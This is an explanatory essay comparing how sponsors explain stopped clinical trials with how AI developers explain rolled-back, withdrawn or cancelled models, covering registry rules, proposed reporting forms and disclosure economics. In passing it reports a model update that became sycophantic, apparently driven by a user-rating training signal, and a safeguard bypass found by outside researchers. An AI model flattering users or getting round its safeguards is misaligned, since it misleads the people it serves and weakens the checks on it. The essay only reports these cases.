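# Disclosure of Reasons When Clinical Trials Are Terminated or AI Models Are Pulled

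## What counts as stopping a trial or pulling a model, and who explains it

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other treatment on volunteers, and some trials stop before their planned end. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes take a model out of use, cancel a launch or halt training. How much outsiders learn about the reason depends a good deal on which of these has happened. In the United States, a trial's sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for it) usually has to enter a short reason in a public registry. An AI developer may publish a couple of thousand words, a sentence or nothing.

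### Trials and their registry

A trial registry is a public database in which the people who run clinical trials describe them and keep the descriptions up to date. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) has operated since February 2000. It now holds more than half a million studies, and the NLM has counted more than 4.5 million unique visitors a month. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, the sponsor or investigator, not the library, supplies and updates the information, and each record carries a disclaimer that a listing does not mean the federal government has evaluated the study.

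A trial that ends normally gets the status "completed". The registry's guide for sponsors, *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, defines three other labels for trials that stop early. A suspended trial may resume. A terminated trial will not resume, and its participants are no longer being treated or examined. A withdrawn trial stopped before it enrolled its first participant.

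The sponsor decides whether to label a trial terminated or completed. Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015), in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, noted that researchers don't agree on a single definition of termination. A sponsor that recruited far fewer people than it wanted may still call the trial completed. One earlier research team, however, counted any trial that reached less than 90% of its recruitment target as discontinued, unless the investigators had reported otherwise.

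### The "Why Study Stopped" field

The status is accompanied by a field called "Why Study Stopped". According to Williams and colleagues, it was introduced in February 2007 as an optional free-text box limited to 160 characters. The limit was still 160 in the October 2019 version of the *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions*, but is now 250, or roughly forty words. The field is now required for studies that started on or after 18 January 2017. The sponsor must fill it in when changing the status to suspended, terminated or withdrawn, as Florida State University's *Clinical Trial Registration Data Elements* notes.

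The rules are much less definite about what sponsors must write. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *What definitions apply to this part?*, defines the field as "a brief explanation of the reason(s)" for the stop. It sets no categories or minimum level of detail, and it does not require sponsors to separate a finding about the drug from a shortage of money. Williams and colleagues suggested a structured menu with a free-text box beside it, which they thought would make the reasons more uniform, accurate and complete, but the field is still free text.

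Lack of space only partly explains why entries are short. Each record also has a "Detailed Description" field that takes 32,000 characters, where a sponsor can explain its reasons. Williams and colleagues found a few records with explanations there, most of them from a single sponsor.

### Kinds of AI pullback

AI has no settled terms like these. "AI pullback" is the umbrella term here, and the table pairs each main kind with the closest event in a clinical trial.

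| AI pullback | What happens | Nearest trial event |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The developer replaces a released version with an earlier one | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes a released model out of use, with no earlier version in its place | Terminated trial |
| Cancelled release | The developer decides not to launch a model it had built or announced | Withdrawn trial |
| Training pause | The developer halts training and may resume it | Suspended trial |
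| Retirement | The developer removes an old model, usually with notice, as newer ones take over | Completed trial, roughly |
| Ordered suspension | A government requires the developer to stop | Clinical hold, an order by the US drug regulator, the FDA, that a trial not start or not continue |

One trap is the word "withdrawn". A withdrawn trial never had a participant, but a withdrawn model has had users, perhaps a great many.

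Retirement is the routine case and is only marginally relevant to this subject. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classifies the company's models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A deprecated model still works for existing customers until a set date, and requests to a retired one fail. Anthropic retires models mostly because of limited capacity, and it says the cost of keeping old models available is roughly proportional to their number. Such a retirement need not imply that anything was wrong with the model.

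A single model's history can involve more than one of these categories. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August of that year and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) then announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but that developers could still use it through the API, the interface by which other software calls a model.

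There appears to be no public registry of AI pullbacks. The closest equivalents are lists of retirement dates, such as Anthropic's page and the unofficial tracker endoflife.date. Anthropic's table lists each model's name, state, deprecation date and tentative retirement date, but not the reason for retirement. A cancelled release or a training pause would not appear in such a list, since customers never had the model. So the developer decides whether to explain a pullback, where, and at what length.

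### Two words and two thousand

In 2022 the drug company Veru began a phase 3 trial of its experimental drug enobosarm, combined with the existing cancer drug abemaciclib, for metastatic breast cancer. Phase 3 is the late stage that normally comes before an application for approval. Five people enrolled. The registry record, *Efficacy & Safety Evaluation of Enobosarm in Combo With Abemaciclib* (2021), now lists the trial as "Terminated" and gives only "Business decision" as the reason. Veru has posted no results there.

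Veru gave shareholders a fuller explanation in a letter about its plans for 2024. It said it was now prioritizing enobosarm as an obesity treatment, to be taken with the new weight-loss drugs, and would continue the breast cancer trial only if it had enough funding. This is consistent with the registry entry and helps explain it, but a patient who looked up the trial would have had to find the letter separately. Like the registry entry, the letter did not report how the five participants had fared.

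OpenAI explained its rollback of a GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem of about two thousand words. A postmortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, why nobody caught it and what will change. OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model too eager to please, and that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely contributed. It also admitted that it had launched the update although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

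These two cases don't show that AI developers explain themselves better than drug companies do. OpenAI chose to write its postmortem, about a fault that users had already seen. Less than a year later, its main stated reason for retiring GPT-4o was low usage. The Decoder reports that only 0.1% of users still picked the model on a given day. The registry ensures that nearly every recent trial that stops early has some kind of entry in a known place, but it doesn't ensure that the entry contains much information.

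### What makes a reason informative

A reason is informative, whatever its length, if it changes what a reader should believe about the product's safety or performance. "Unexpected liver injuries" is an informative reason. "Slow recruitment" may be specific, true, and useful to anyone planning a similar trial, but readers normally learn little about the drug from it.

The idea has a simple form in probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that the product has a safety or performance problem, and r the reason the company publishes. By Bayes' rule, a reader who already knows that the trial or model has stopped should revise the odds of H as follows:

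odds of H after reading r = odds of H before × P(r given H) / P(r given not H)

The last fraction determines how much a stated reason should change the reader's estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of a problem at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. If companies write "business decision" in 30% of stops where there is a problem and 30% of stops where there is none, the fraction is 1 and the estimate stays at 25%. If they write "liver injuries" in 20% of stops where there is a problem and 1% of stops where there is none, the fraction is 20, the odds become 20 to 3, and the estimate rises to about 87%.

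A reassuring reason can be as informative as an alarming one, but only if companies with something to hide seldom give it. When Pfizer ended a small trial of the cancer drug PF-08046037, it cited "strategic business reasons" in the trial's registry entry and stressed that safety and efficacy had not driven the decision, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer culls early PD-L1 asset after series of clinical wins*. How reassuring that is depends on how often such statements are accurate.

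A stop is also informative in itself, before anyone gives a reason. The trade publication Clinical Trials Arena followed an earlier Pfizer cancer drug, PF-07260437, whose trial changed from "completed" to "terminated" in the registry one 9 November, with an internal business decision given as the reason. The next day, analysts at GlobalData, the publication's parent company, cut their estimate of the drug's chance of advancing to the next stage of development by 24 percentage points in ovarian cancer, to 36%, and by more than 30 points in two other cancers. When a registry entry is vague, readers make their own guess about why the trial stopped.

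### Who reads the reasons

Trial participants have the most personal claim to an explanation. They took a risk on the understanding that it would produce knowledge, and patients considering another trial of the same drug want to know what happened in the last one. But the wording they find is often unhelpful. At a National Library of Medicine discussion of the website, one speaker remarked that "terminated" sounds frightening, and that many patients and non-specialist doctors would not understand an entry that gave "futility" as the reason. Futility means that an early look at the data indicated the trial was very unlikely to show a benefit, which is highly informative to readers who know the term.

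Users of an AI model may want an explanation for practical or emotional reasons. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people who took the loss of the model personally. Business customers need to keep their software running. Anthropic emails those affected and recommends a replacement, and for many of them the date the model is pulled probably matters more than the reason.

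Researchers analyse the reasons for stopping across many trials. Failed trials are hard to study because journals favour successful ones, so one study, described by the European molecular biology laboratory EMBL, used the registry's free-text reasons. It found that genetic evidence supporting a treatment halves the odds that its trial will stop early. Rival developers look for reasons that bear on their own products. A company whose drug works in the same way as the one in a stopped trial wants to know about liver injuries, and an AI laboratory that trains on user ratings had good reason to read OpenAI's postmortem closely.

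Regulators need reasons to judge whether other patients or users are at risk, and they can sometimes get them by a separate route. In the UK, a sponsor that ends a trial early gives a brief explanation on its end-of-trial declaration form, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Investors want to know how a stop affects the company's value. A company has the most reason to reassure investors, and it may well describe the same event differently to them and to a registry.

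### Where the comparison breaks down

A trial has a protocol, a written description of its objectives, design and methods, which implies a planned end. The "Why Study Stopped" field applies to a trial that stops "prior to its planned completion as anticipated by the protocol". An AI model usually has neither a protocol nor a planned end. Anthropic comes closest, with tentative retirement dates of "not sooner than" a given day, and it tells users that it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. But if a developer drops a model before announcing it, outsiders may never know there was anything to explain. A rule requiring reasons for AI pullbacks would first have to define which events count, which trial registration already largely does for trials.

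Trials and AI models also differ in whom they affect and how many. Williams and colleagues found a median of 21 participants, against a median target of 94, among terminated trials with posted results and a known enrolment target. A popular model can have millions of users. But trial volunteers consented to an experiment on their own bodies, and nobody can take back a dose. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, although a rollback does not undo what people did on the model's advice in the meantime. The number of people affected makes the case for explanation look stronger for AI, while the direct physical risk and the promise to volunteers make it look stronger for trials.

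People who accept all of this still disagree about what companies should owe the public. Some want a legal duty to publish the reason for every stop, chosen from fixed categories so that companies can no longer use "business decision" as a catch-all. Others think a public duty would produce careful, empty wording, and prefer voluntary explanations combined with confidential reports to regulators. A third group thinks stated reasons matter less than evidence, and wants companies to publish the trial data or the model's test results so readers can judge for themselves.

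## The case for a legal duty to publish reasons in fixed categories

Different groups have argued for parts of this position. Doctors and journal editors say that a sponsor owes something to the people it experiments on. Researchers who study trial registries want others to learn from failures, and they have designed most of the remedy. For AI, the nearest equivalents are proposals to make developers report incidents, though incidents and model withdrawals overlap only partly.

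### The CONVINCE trial and the debt to participants

CONVINCE was a trial of Covera, a slow-release form of the blood-pressure drug verapamil. Researchers designed the trial after suggestions that older drugs of this type might be linked to cancer and heart problems, and Covera's maker, G.D. Searle, paid for it. *Principal Results of the Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation of Cardiovascular End Points*, by Black, Elliott and colleagues, reports that the trial enrolled 16,602 people at 661 centres in 15 countries and gave each person either Covera or one of two standard drugs. The researchers planned to track strokes, heart attacks and other events for five years, according to ACC's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010).

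The sponsor closed the trial at the end of 2000, after an average of three years of follow-up. Pharmacia had acquired Searle that April. The Associated Press reported that the company had spent around $50 million and that it cited "commercial reasons" without elaborating. By then, 364 people on Covera and 365 on the standard drugs had had a stroke or heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. The margin of error ran from 12% fewer events on Covera to 18% more, so the trial could not establish that the treatments were equivalent.

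The medical journal *JAMA* published the unfinished trial's results in April 2003. In an accompanying editorial, Bruce Psaty, a heart specialist, and Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the journal, wrote that medical research involves "a social duty and moral responsibility that transcends quarterly business plans". Rennie told HealthDay that a company that buys another must also fulfil its obligations to patients (*A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short*, 2003).

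Others have described the obligation as a contract. *17-Hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prolong pregnancy after preterm rupture of the membranes* quotes Lièvre and colleagues, who held that a study's investigators and sponsor promise to use "all possible means to make the patient's participation useful to the community". The trial reported in that paper had itself stopped early, with only 12 participants, because of problems with the drug's manufacture and approval. Its investigators published the reason and the results anyway, since otherwise those 12 would have taken part for nothing.

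Opponents of the duty could fairly reply that Psaty and Rennie objected to the stopping of CONVINCE, not to the brevity of the explanation, and that a duty to publish reasons would not have kept the trial going. *The Calcium Channel Blocker Verapamil (COVERA HS) For High Blood Pressure* (2003), in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, proposed a remedy that might have. Consent forms should promise that the sponsor will not stop the trial for commercial reasons, and participants should be able to sue if it does.

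*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined the documents of 42 trials and found that in 23 of them the sponsor could stop for any reason. A duty to disclose is milder than a limit on that freedom, because sponsors could still stop a trial for any reason but would have to say what it was.

CONVINCE also shows how a fuller reason could have helped the company. Henry Black, who led the trial, told HealthDay that it stopped "as far as we know" for business reasons connected with the merger, so he was partly guessing. He also said that the sponsor had not seen the results and would have continued if it had, because Covera was close to showing a benefit against heart attacks (though patients taking it had somewhat more strokes). Worst Pills, Best Pills, which had the same two words to go on, discussed the case as part of the industry's habit of burying unwelcome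 research. If Black was right, the company could have cleared itself of that particular suspicion by adding one sentence saying that nobody who made the decision had seen the comparative results.

Participants can have the same worry about their own health. In *Occurrence and management of premature clinical trial termination*, a survey of UK healthcare professionals, only five of roughly ninety respondents described participants or families who were anxious about health after a trial stopped, including about whether the treatment had been doing harm. But an explanation of "commercial reasons" does not tell participants whether the treatment was harming them, and *Predictive modeling of clinical trial terminations using feature engineering and embedding learning* notes that sponsors and investigators do not always tell participants about a termination or its reasons.

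Psaty also told AP that stopping trials for commercial reasons will make it harder to recruit for trials in general. If he is right, a company that stops a trial without a proper explanation bears only part of the harm, and every other sponsor looking for volunteers bears the rest. This helps explain why advocates want a law and don't just appeal to companies' consciences. However, explanations may not fully repair the damage. One respondent to the UK survey said that clinical staff thought less of research after a trial stopped for lack of benefit to patients, even though that is among the most respectable reasons for stopping.

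### Failures that others cannot see

A duty to publish reasons would also help companies learn from each other's failures. If a company ends a trial because it discovers that a class of drugs injures the liver, but records the reason as a "business decision", the next company may test a similar drug on new volunteers without knowing the risk. The first company gains little by publishing, since most of the benefit goes to its rivals, so even companies with nothing discreditable to hide will probably disclose too little.

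Routine reasons, such as a lack of money, are also useful if someone can count them. *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency* cites a finding that 5.6% of registered adult cancer trials failed to finish because of an inadequate budget. An ethics committee that knows this can ask for proof of funding before the first patient enrols. In *Learning from failure*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2012) set up a study dedicated to discontinued randomized trials.

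Reasons for termination can be counted only if they mean the same thing in every record, which free text makes difficult. In 2015, Pak and colleagues tried to standardize the reasons after the fact for all 3,122 trials then marked as terminated on ClinicalTrials.gov. They developed a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list with one term for each kind of reason, and assigned each trial up to three terms. EASE's *Reasons for abandoning clinical trials*, which summarizes a *Science* news story about the work, notes that the hope was to reduce the number of terminated trials and that the explanations were often hazy.

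For about three-quarters of the trials, the stated reason was too vague for Pak and colleagues to tell whether the decision was based on an analysis of the data. Better vocabulary cannot recover information that sponsors left out, so they proposed four questions for sponsors to answer when they terminate a trial. Williams and colleagues, who worked at the registry, similarly suggested a menu plus free text.

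### How the required question would work

Under this remedy, when a trial stops, the sponsor ticks every reason that applies from a fixed list and marks the main one. It must also state whether findings about the product contributed to the decision, and explain its answer in free text. The registry publishes the whole entry, and the law penalizes sponsors that leave it blank or fill it in falsely.

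The compulsory question is the most important part of the duty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 trials stop early, 28 of them because of data from the trial. Half of those 28 sponsors say so, and the other 14 write "business decision". Another 10 trials stop for purely commercial reasons, and their sponsors also write "business decision". The remaining 62 stop for reasons such as slow recruitment, and their sponsors say that.

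In this example, 24 entries contain the words "business decision", and 14 of them actually describe data-driven stops. Seeing the phrase should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a data-driven stop from 28% to 58%. The phrase should therefore alarm readers, who will also suspect the 10 sponsors who told the truth and had no way to prove it.

If the same 24 sponsors have to answer the question about findings, the result depends on how many of the 14 are honest.

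| How the 14 sponsors with something to hide answer | Entries admitting that findings contributed | Entries denying it | Share of denials that hide a data-driven stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthfully | 14 | 10 | 0% |
| Half truthfully | 7 | 17 | 41% |
| All falsely | 0 | 24 | 58% |

If none of the 14 lie, the two groups separate completely and the 10 commercial stops are cleared, but if all of them lie, readers are where they started. A denial lowers the reader's estimate below the original 28% only if no more than three of the 14 lie.

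Advocates can still argue that the question makes evasion easier to expose. A company can call almost any stop a "business decision" without saying anything false, but a false "no" is a definite misstatement in a public record, which an investigator, a former employee or a regulator with the data could contradict. That should make some companies more careful, though how many is an empirical matter and depends on whether anybody checks.

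The question also needs more answers than yes and no. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting which treatment, and the sponsor may not know how the product is doing. If Black's account is right, the accurate answer for CONVINCE was that the people who decided to stop it had seen no comparative results. A plain "no" could also have meant that they had seen the results and found nothing wrong.

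### Several causes at once

One objection is that these decisions seldom have a single cause. A board might move a trial's funding elsewhere because the drug's results are middling, recruitment is slow, and a rival has got ahead. Requiring the company to choose one category would replace a vague statement with a wrong one.

This is a good objection to a form that allows only one reason, but it has much less force against a form that allows several, as the vocabulary of Pak and colleagues already did. Williams and colleagues found more than one reason in only 6% of the terminated trials they studied, although a 160-character field leaves little room for a full list. For those trials, they had to choose a primary reason themselves, ranking scientific data above everything else, and they conceded that this could have misclassified some trials. It would be better for the sponsor, who was there,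 to rank the reasons.

A sponsor could still tick every category. Requiring it to mark a main reason helps a little. Asking whether findings contributed to the decision helps more, because even a small contribution counts. A company should answer yes if middling results made it easier to move the money elsewhere.

A harder problem is that categories become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that a list of AI technologies drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list keeps it useful but makes new records hard to compare with those from earlier years. Drug trials have failed in much the same ways for decades, so fixed categories suit them better than they suit AI.

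### Who argues for the same in AI

American law has no general duty of this kind for AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad requirement that developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour. Many proposals would change that, but the reports they call for are nearly always triggered by harm, a near miss or a worrying capability.

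The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has made the most direct case for mandatory reporting. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* observes that existing databases of AI incidents rely mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers who enter data, and unsteady donations. CSET researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase propose combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. A later CSET paper sets out standard components for the mandatory reports, which Sidhu and colleagues list as the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context. Dixon and Frase include near misses, so a model pulled just before it hurt someone might qualify.

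Other proposals add details. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and some form of regulatory credit for companies that voluntarily report near misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) returns to the argument from learning and would use the reports to improve developers' security and safety procedures.

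Some proposals call for disclosure of what models can do, or how companies use them, before anything goes wrong. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, ask for information on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models that a company uses only in-house. Such reports might well mention a paused or abandoned model, but none of these proposals focuses on why it was dropped.

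The closest work on pullbacks is *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which sets out what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, from blocking particular users to removing the model from the market or destroying it. It recommends that the developer notify customers, alert regulators and review the episode afterwards. It does not call for a public statement of reasons, and it does not cover releases cancelled before launch. It also warns that companies have reputational, financial and legal reasons not to pull a model, and that one that acts early may lose ground to less careful competitors. Advocates of a legal duty can argue from this that if every developer must explain its pullbacks, candour puts each at less of a disadvantage. But the same warning suggests that a developer that dreads having to explain a pullback may leave the model running.

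Under an incident rule, a developer must report only if there has been an incident, and the developer is often the first to judge whether there has. Suppose it finds a serious fault in testing, cancels the launch and cites "strategic priorities". No outsider has been harmed, so perhaps no report is due. If the pullback itself triggers the duty, the developer must answer the question about findings whatever label it prefers. This trigger is the main feature of the trial registry that the AI proposals lack.

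### A form for AI pullbacks

Most of the parts for such a form already exist. The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues has tick-boxes, free text and room for several contributing factors, but it is designed for incidents. Its "end date" is the date the system returned to normal functioning, which doesn't fit a model that is permanently withdrawn. The European Commission's template of November 2025 comes a little closer. It covers serious incidents and the measures taken to address them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A withdrawal could therefore appear there as a remedy, but only if a serious incident had made a report necessary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) usefully adds requirements for the exact version of the model and a log of changes for each new version.

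A form built from these parts might look like this.

| Field | What the developer enters | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rollback, withdrawal, cancelled release, training pause or ordered suspension | New |
| Model | Exact version, and any version that replaces it | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* |
| Dates | When the developer noticed a problem, decided and acted, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Sidhu and colleagues, adapted |
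| Reasons | All that apply, with the main one marked: safety finding, misuse, security, poor performance, cost or computing capacity, low use, government order, business strategy, other | Pak and colleagues, adapted |
| Findings | Whether findings about the model's safety or performance contributed: yes, no, not yet known, or not examined | New |
| Explanation | What the developer found and what it will change, in free text | Williams and colleagues, adapted |
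| Stage | Initial, follow-up or final report | Sidhu and colleagues |

The last field is there because developers often act before they understand the problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, its stated reason was that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On the form, OpenAI would enter this as "not yet known", and it would have to file a follow-up report saying whether the model had reached the threshold or that the question was still open.

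Outsiders still could not tell whether a developer had skipped the form for a model it never announced. A clinical trial enters the registry while it is still running, so outsiders can see if no report follows. To make the same check possible for AI, a law would have to require developers to register large training runs before they begin, which demands much more of them than giving a reason when the runs end.

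## The case against a public duty: voluntary explanations and confidential reports

Some opponents of a public duty to disclose reasons want companies to decide for themselves what to say about a stopped trial or a pulled model. Others would require companies to give their reasons to a regulator, but would keep those reasons from the public. Industry groups often draw on both positions, although the second still imposes a duty to report.

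### What a company can say when nobody makes it

A voluntary explanation can include details that a standard form would leave out. Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) when it was about to restore a model it had suspended after a government order. On a form, the main entry would have been "government order". The post explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and that every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit in their report. It also says that the fix would block more harmless requests during routine coding, a detail few forms would require.

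The obvious reply is that a form sets a minimum, and a company can always write more. In a free-form account, a company also argues its own case. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and chose comparisons that supported this. It may well have been right, but a company with a less flattering story can also choose its comparisons or leave them out.

Drug companies' record casts doubt on the claim that voluntary accounts tell readers more. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong with the application. A 2015 analysis by FDA researchers found that companies announcing such a refusal left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies failed to mention it about 40% of the time. The FDA had an interest in citing these figures because it was defending its decision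 to publish the letters, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies will explain themselves well voluntarily.

### Lawyers' wording

A legal duty to give reasons makes people write cautiously because it exposes them to legal risk. The draft US registry rule required anyone submitting a record to certify that it was truthful and not misleading, and to acknowledge possible civil or criminal liability. BIO (2015), the biotechnology industry's trade association, objected that this could punish people for clerical errors. It also worried about liability for plain-language summaries of results, and wanted a notice telling readers to rely on the product label alone. A sponsor who fears prosecution over an imprecise sentence will write as little as possible, for example by giving only "business decision" as the reason.

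BIO's proposed remedy would meet much of this objection. It asked that the law at least require an intent to deceive, and under such a law an honest sponsor could safely be specific. Lawyers would still review voluntary explanations, since a company with shareholders has to be careful in its press releases too. Supporters of voluntary explanation need to show that a duty makes explanations less informative, which means comparing what companies wrote before and after a law imposed one.

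### Would companies stop less often?

The most serious objection is that a company that must explain every pause may pause less. Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a dangerous fault. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L what the company would lose by leaving a faulty model running, C the cost of pulling it, and D the cost of having to explain. Without a duty to explain, the company pulls the model if

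p > C / L

and with one, only if

p > (C + D) / L

With invented figures of $100 million for L, $10 million for C and $5 million for D, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. The duty therefore prevents pullbacks when the company puts the chance of a fault between 10% and 15%. These are precautionary pullbacks, made on little more than suspicion, and the public would probably want more of them.

The weak point is D, which may be small or even negative. Readers already draw conclusions from an unexplained stop, as analysts did when they marked down Pfizer's cancer drug the day after its trial's status changed to "terminated". A developer with an innocent reason gains from giving it, if people believe it. The size and sign of D are therefore empirical questions, and they are hard to answer because nobody keeps a list of the pullbacks that companies decided against.

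The objection is stronger for AI than for drugs. An ethics committee or the FDA can halt a trial that its sponsor wants to continue, but an AI developer usually decides alone whether to pull a model. If a disclosure rule makes the developer hesitate, there may be nobody else to act.

### Plans and methods as trade secrets

A company's reason for stopping a trial can reveal where it is investing or which method has failed. BIO argued that biotechnology companies need to attract investment for a decade or more, and that premature disclosure could cause them to lose trade secrets and intellectual property. PhRMA, the drug industry's other main American trade group, opposed a proposal to release patient-level trial data. According to BioCentury's *PhRMA opposes EMA, FDA transparency policies*, the group warned that competitors could win approval "with little effort or investment".

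Two commenters on the draft registry rule applied this argument to the reasons for stopping a trial. They wanted sponsors to give a reason only when it was directly related to safety, arguing that any other reason was a business reason and therefore confidential. The government refused, replying that a brief explanation need not contain anything confidential and that the law authorized publication even if it did. This resolved the legal problem, but the government also conceded that a sponsor can satisfy the rule with very little explanation.

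The commenters' proposal deserves more credit than it received. If sponsors had to report every safety reason and nothing else, and faced real penalties for hiding one, a blank entry would suggest that safety was not the reason. Readers would get much of the information that the compulsory question about findings is meant to provide, and companies could keep their plans confidential. The main gap is efficacy, because the entry would also be blank for a drug that was harmless but didn't work.

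BIO similarly wanted sponsors to post trial results for unapproved products only when they had ended a pivotal trial for safety reasons. So the industry and the advocates of disclosure are fairly close on safety findings, and disagree mainly about drugs that don't work and business plans. The same division would suit AI fairly well, because a developer can say that a safety finding contributed to its decision to pull a model without describing the training method involved. OpenAI went further in its GPT-4o postmortem by naming the training signal it suspected.

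### The argument from silence

Economists have a more ambitious argument against a duty to disclose, based on results that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* summarizes them as showing that firms disclose everything if nothing prevents them, because investors take silence to mean the worst.

Suppose three firms each stop a trial. Firm A's drug was doing well and would be worth $90 million to an investor who knew the results. Firm B's drug had middling results and would be worth $60 million. Firm C's drug injured people and would be worth $30 million. Investors know these three values but not which firm has which. If all three firms say nothing, investors value each drug at the average, $60 million.

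Firm A gains by publishing its reason, so it does. Investors now know that any silent firm is B or C, and value it at $45 million. B is worth more than that, so it publishes its reason too. Only C is left, and investors can infer from its silence exactly what it hoped to hide. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for stopped trials, a law would add nothing, since every company would either explain itself or be found out.

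Unravelling requires, among other things, that companies lose nothing by speaking and that investors can trust what they hear. If C can also claim that its drug was doing well, A's announcement is worthless. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explicitly assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements about what they know. But the reason for stopping a trial is often hard to verify without the data.

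Trade secrets change the result by making it costly to explain a stop. Suppose an explanation reveals plans worth $20 million to rivals. A still explains, because the $70 million it would have left is more than silence would bring. But B would have only $40 million left if it explained, so it does better to stay silent with C at $45 million, and silence can then mean either a middling drug or a harmful one.

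Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up a harder puzzle: why managers also withhold information that would be of no use to a rival. The answer is that outsiders may not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. Suppose 30 companies stop a trial. Twelve have not seen any results, and their drugs are worth $60 million on average. The other 18 have seen results, and six of them are in the position of A, six of B and six of C. The A and B firms speak. The silent group consists of the 12 uninformed companies and the six C firms, and its average value is

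(12 × 60 + 6 × 30) / 18 = 50

Investors therefore value a silent company at $50 million. B has no reason to stay silent, because investors value it at $60 million if it speaks. But each C firm gains $20 million by staying silent, because investors can't distinguish it from the 12 companies that have nothing to tell. Each of those 12 loses $10 million for the same reason.

| Firm | True value | Speech is free and all firms have results | Speech costs $20m | Some firms have no results |
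|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90m | Speaks, gets $90m | Speaks, keeps $70m | Speaks, gets $90m |
| B | $60m | Speaks, gets $60m | Silent, gets $45m | Speaks, gets $60m |
| C | $30m | Exposed, gets $30m | Silent, gets $45m | Silent, gets $50m |

Dye's case fits stopped trials and pulled models fairly well. In a blinded trial the sponsor may not know how the drug was doing, as Henry Black said of CONVINCE, and a developer may pull a model before it has finished testing it. A company can't easily prove that it doesn't know something. It can also delay disclosure. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, studied the timing of disclosure when investors are unsure whether a firm is informed. A developer that says it is "still investigating" six months later may be telling the truth, or may be waiting for people to lose interest.

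The argument also depends on how suspicious readers are. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models investors who underreact when a company gives no earnings forecast. They read its silence as better news than it is, so companies are under less pressure to disclose and do so less. Patients looking up a trial are unlikely to be more suspicious than professional investors. If unravelling worked well in practice, registry entries would be much more informative than Pak and colleagues found them.

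Dye's reply therefore supports at least the compulsory question about findings, with "not examined" as one of the answers. The 12 uninformed companies could then distinguish themselves from the six with something to hide, if those six expected somebody to check their answers.

### Telling the regulator in confidence

Supporters of confidential reporting can agree with all of this and still object to publication. American drug regulation has long worked roughly as they would like. Before testing a new drug on people, a company usually files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA will not disclose even that the application exists unless someone has already made it public. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025)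 describes rules that similarly barred the FDA from revealing the application for a drug awaiting approval, or any data in it. The company itself gets full explanations, including the reasons for a clinical hold.

One justification for the secrecy is that it protects the commercial plans and methods already discussed. Another is that a company will tell a regulator more if its rivals can't see what it says. BIO added that patients gain little from seeing an unapproved drug's results because they cannot use the drug. Trial volunteers do take unapproved drugs, but BIO answered that other controls already protect them from undue risk.

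The registry publishes whatever reason the sponsor gives for stopping a trial. The FDA may hold a file that contradicts that reason, but secrecy generally prevents it from saying so. The FDA complained of a similar problem when it refused approval, saying that companies often misrepresented its reasons to the public.

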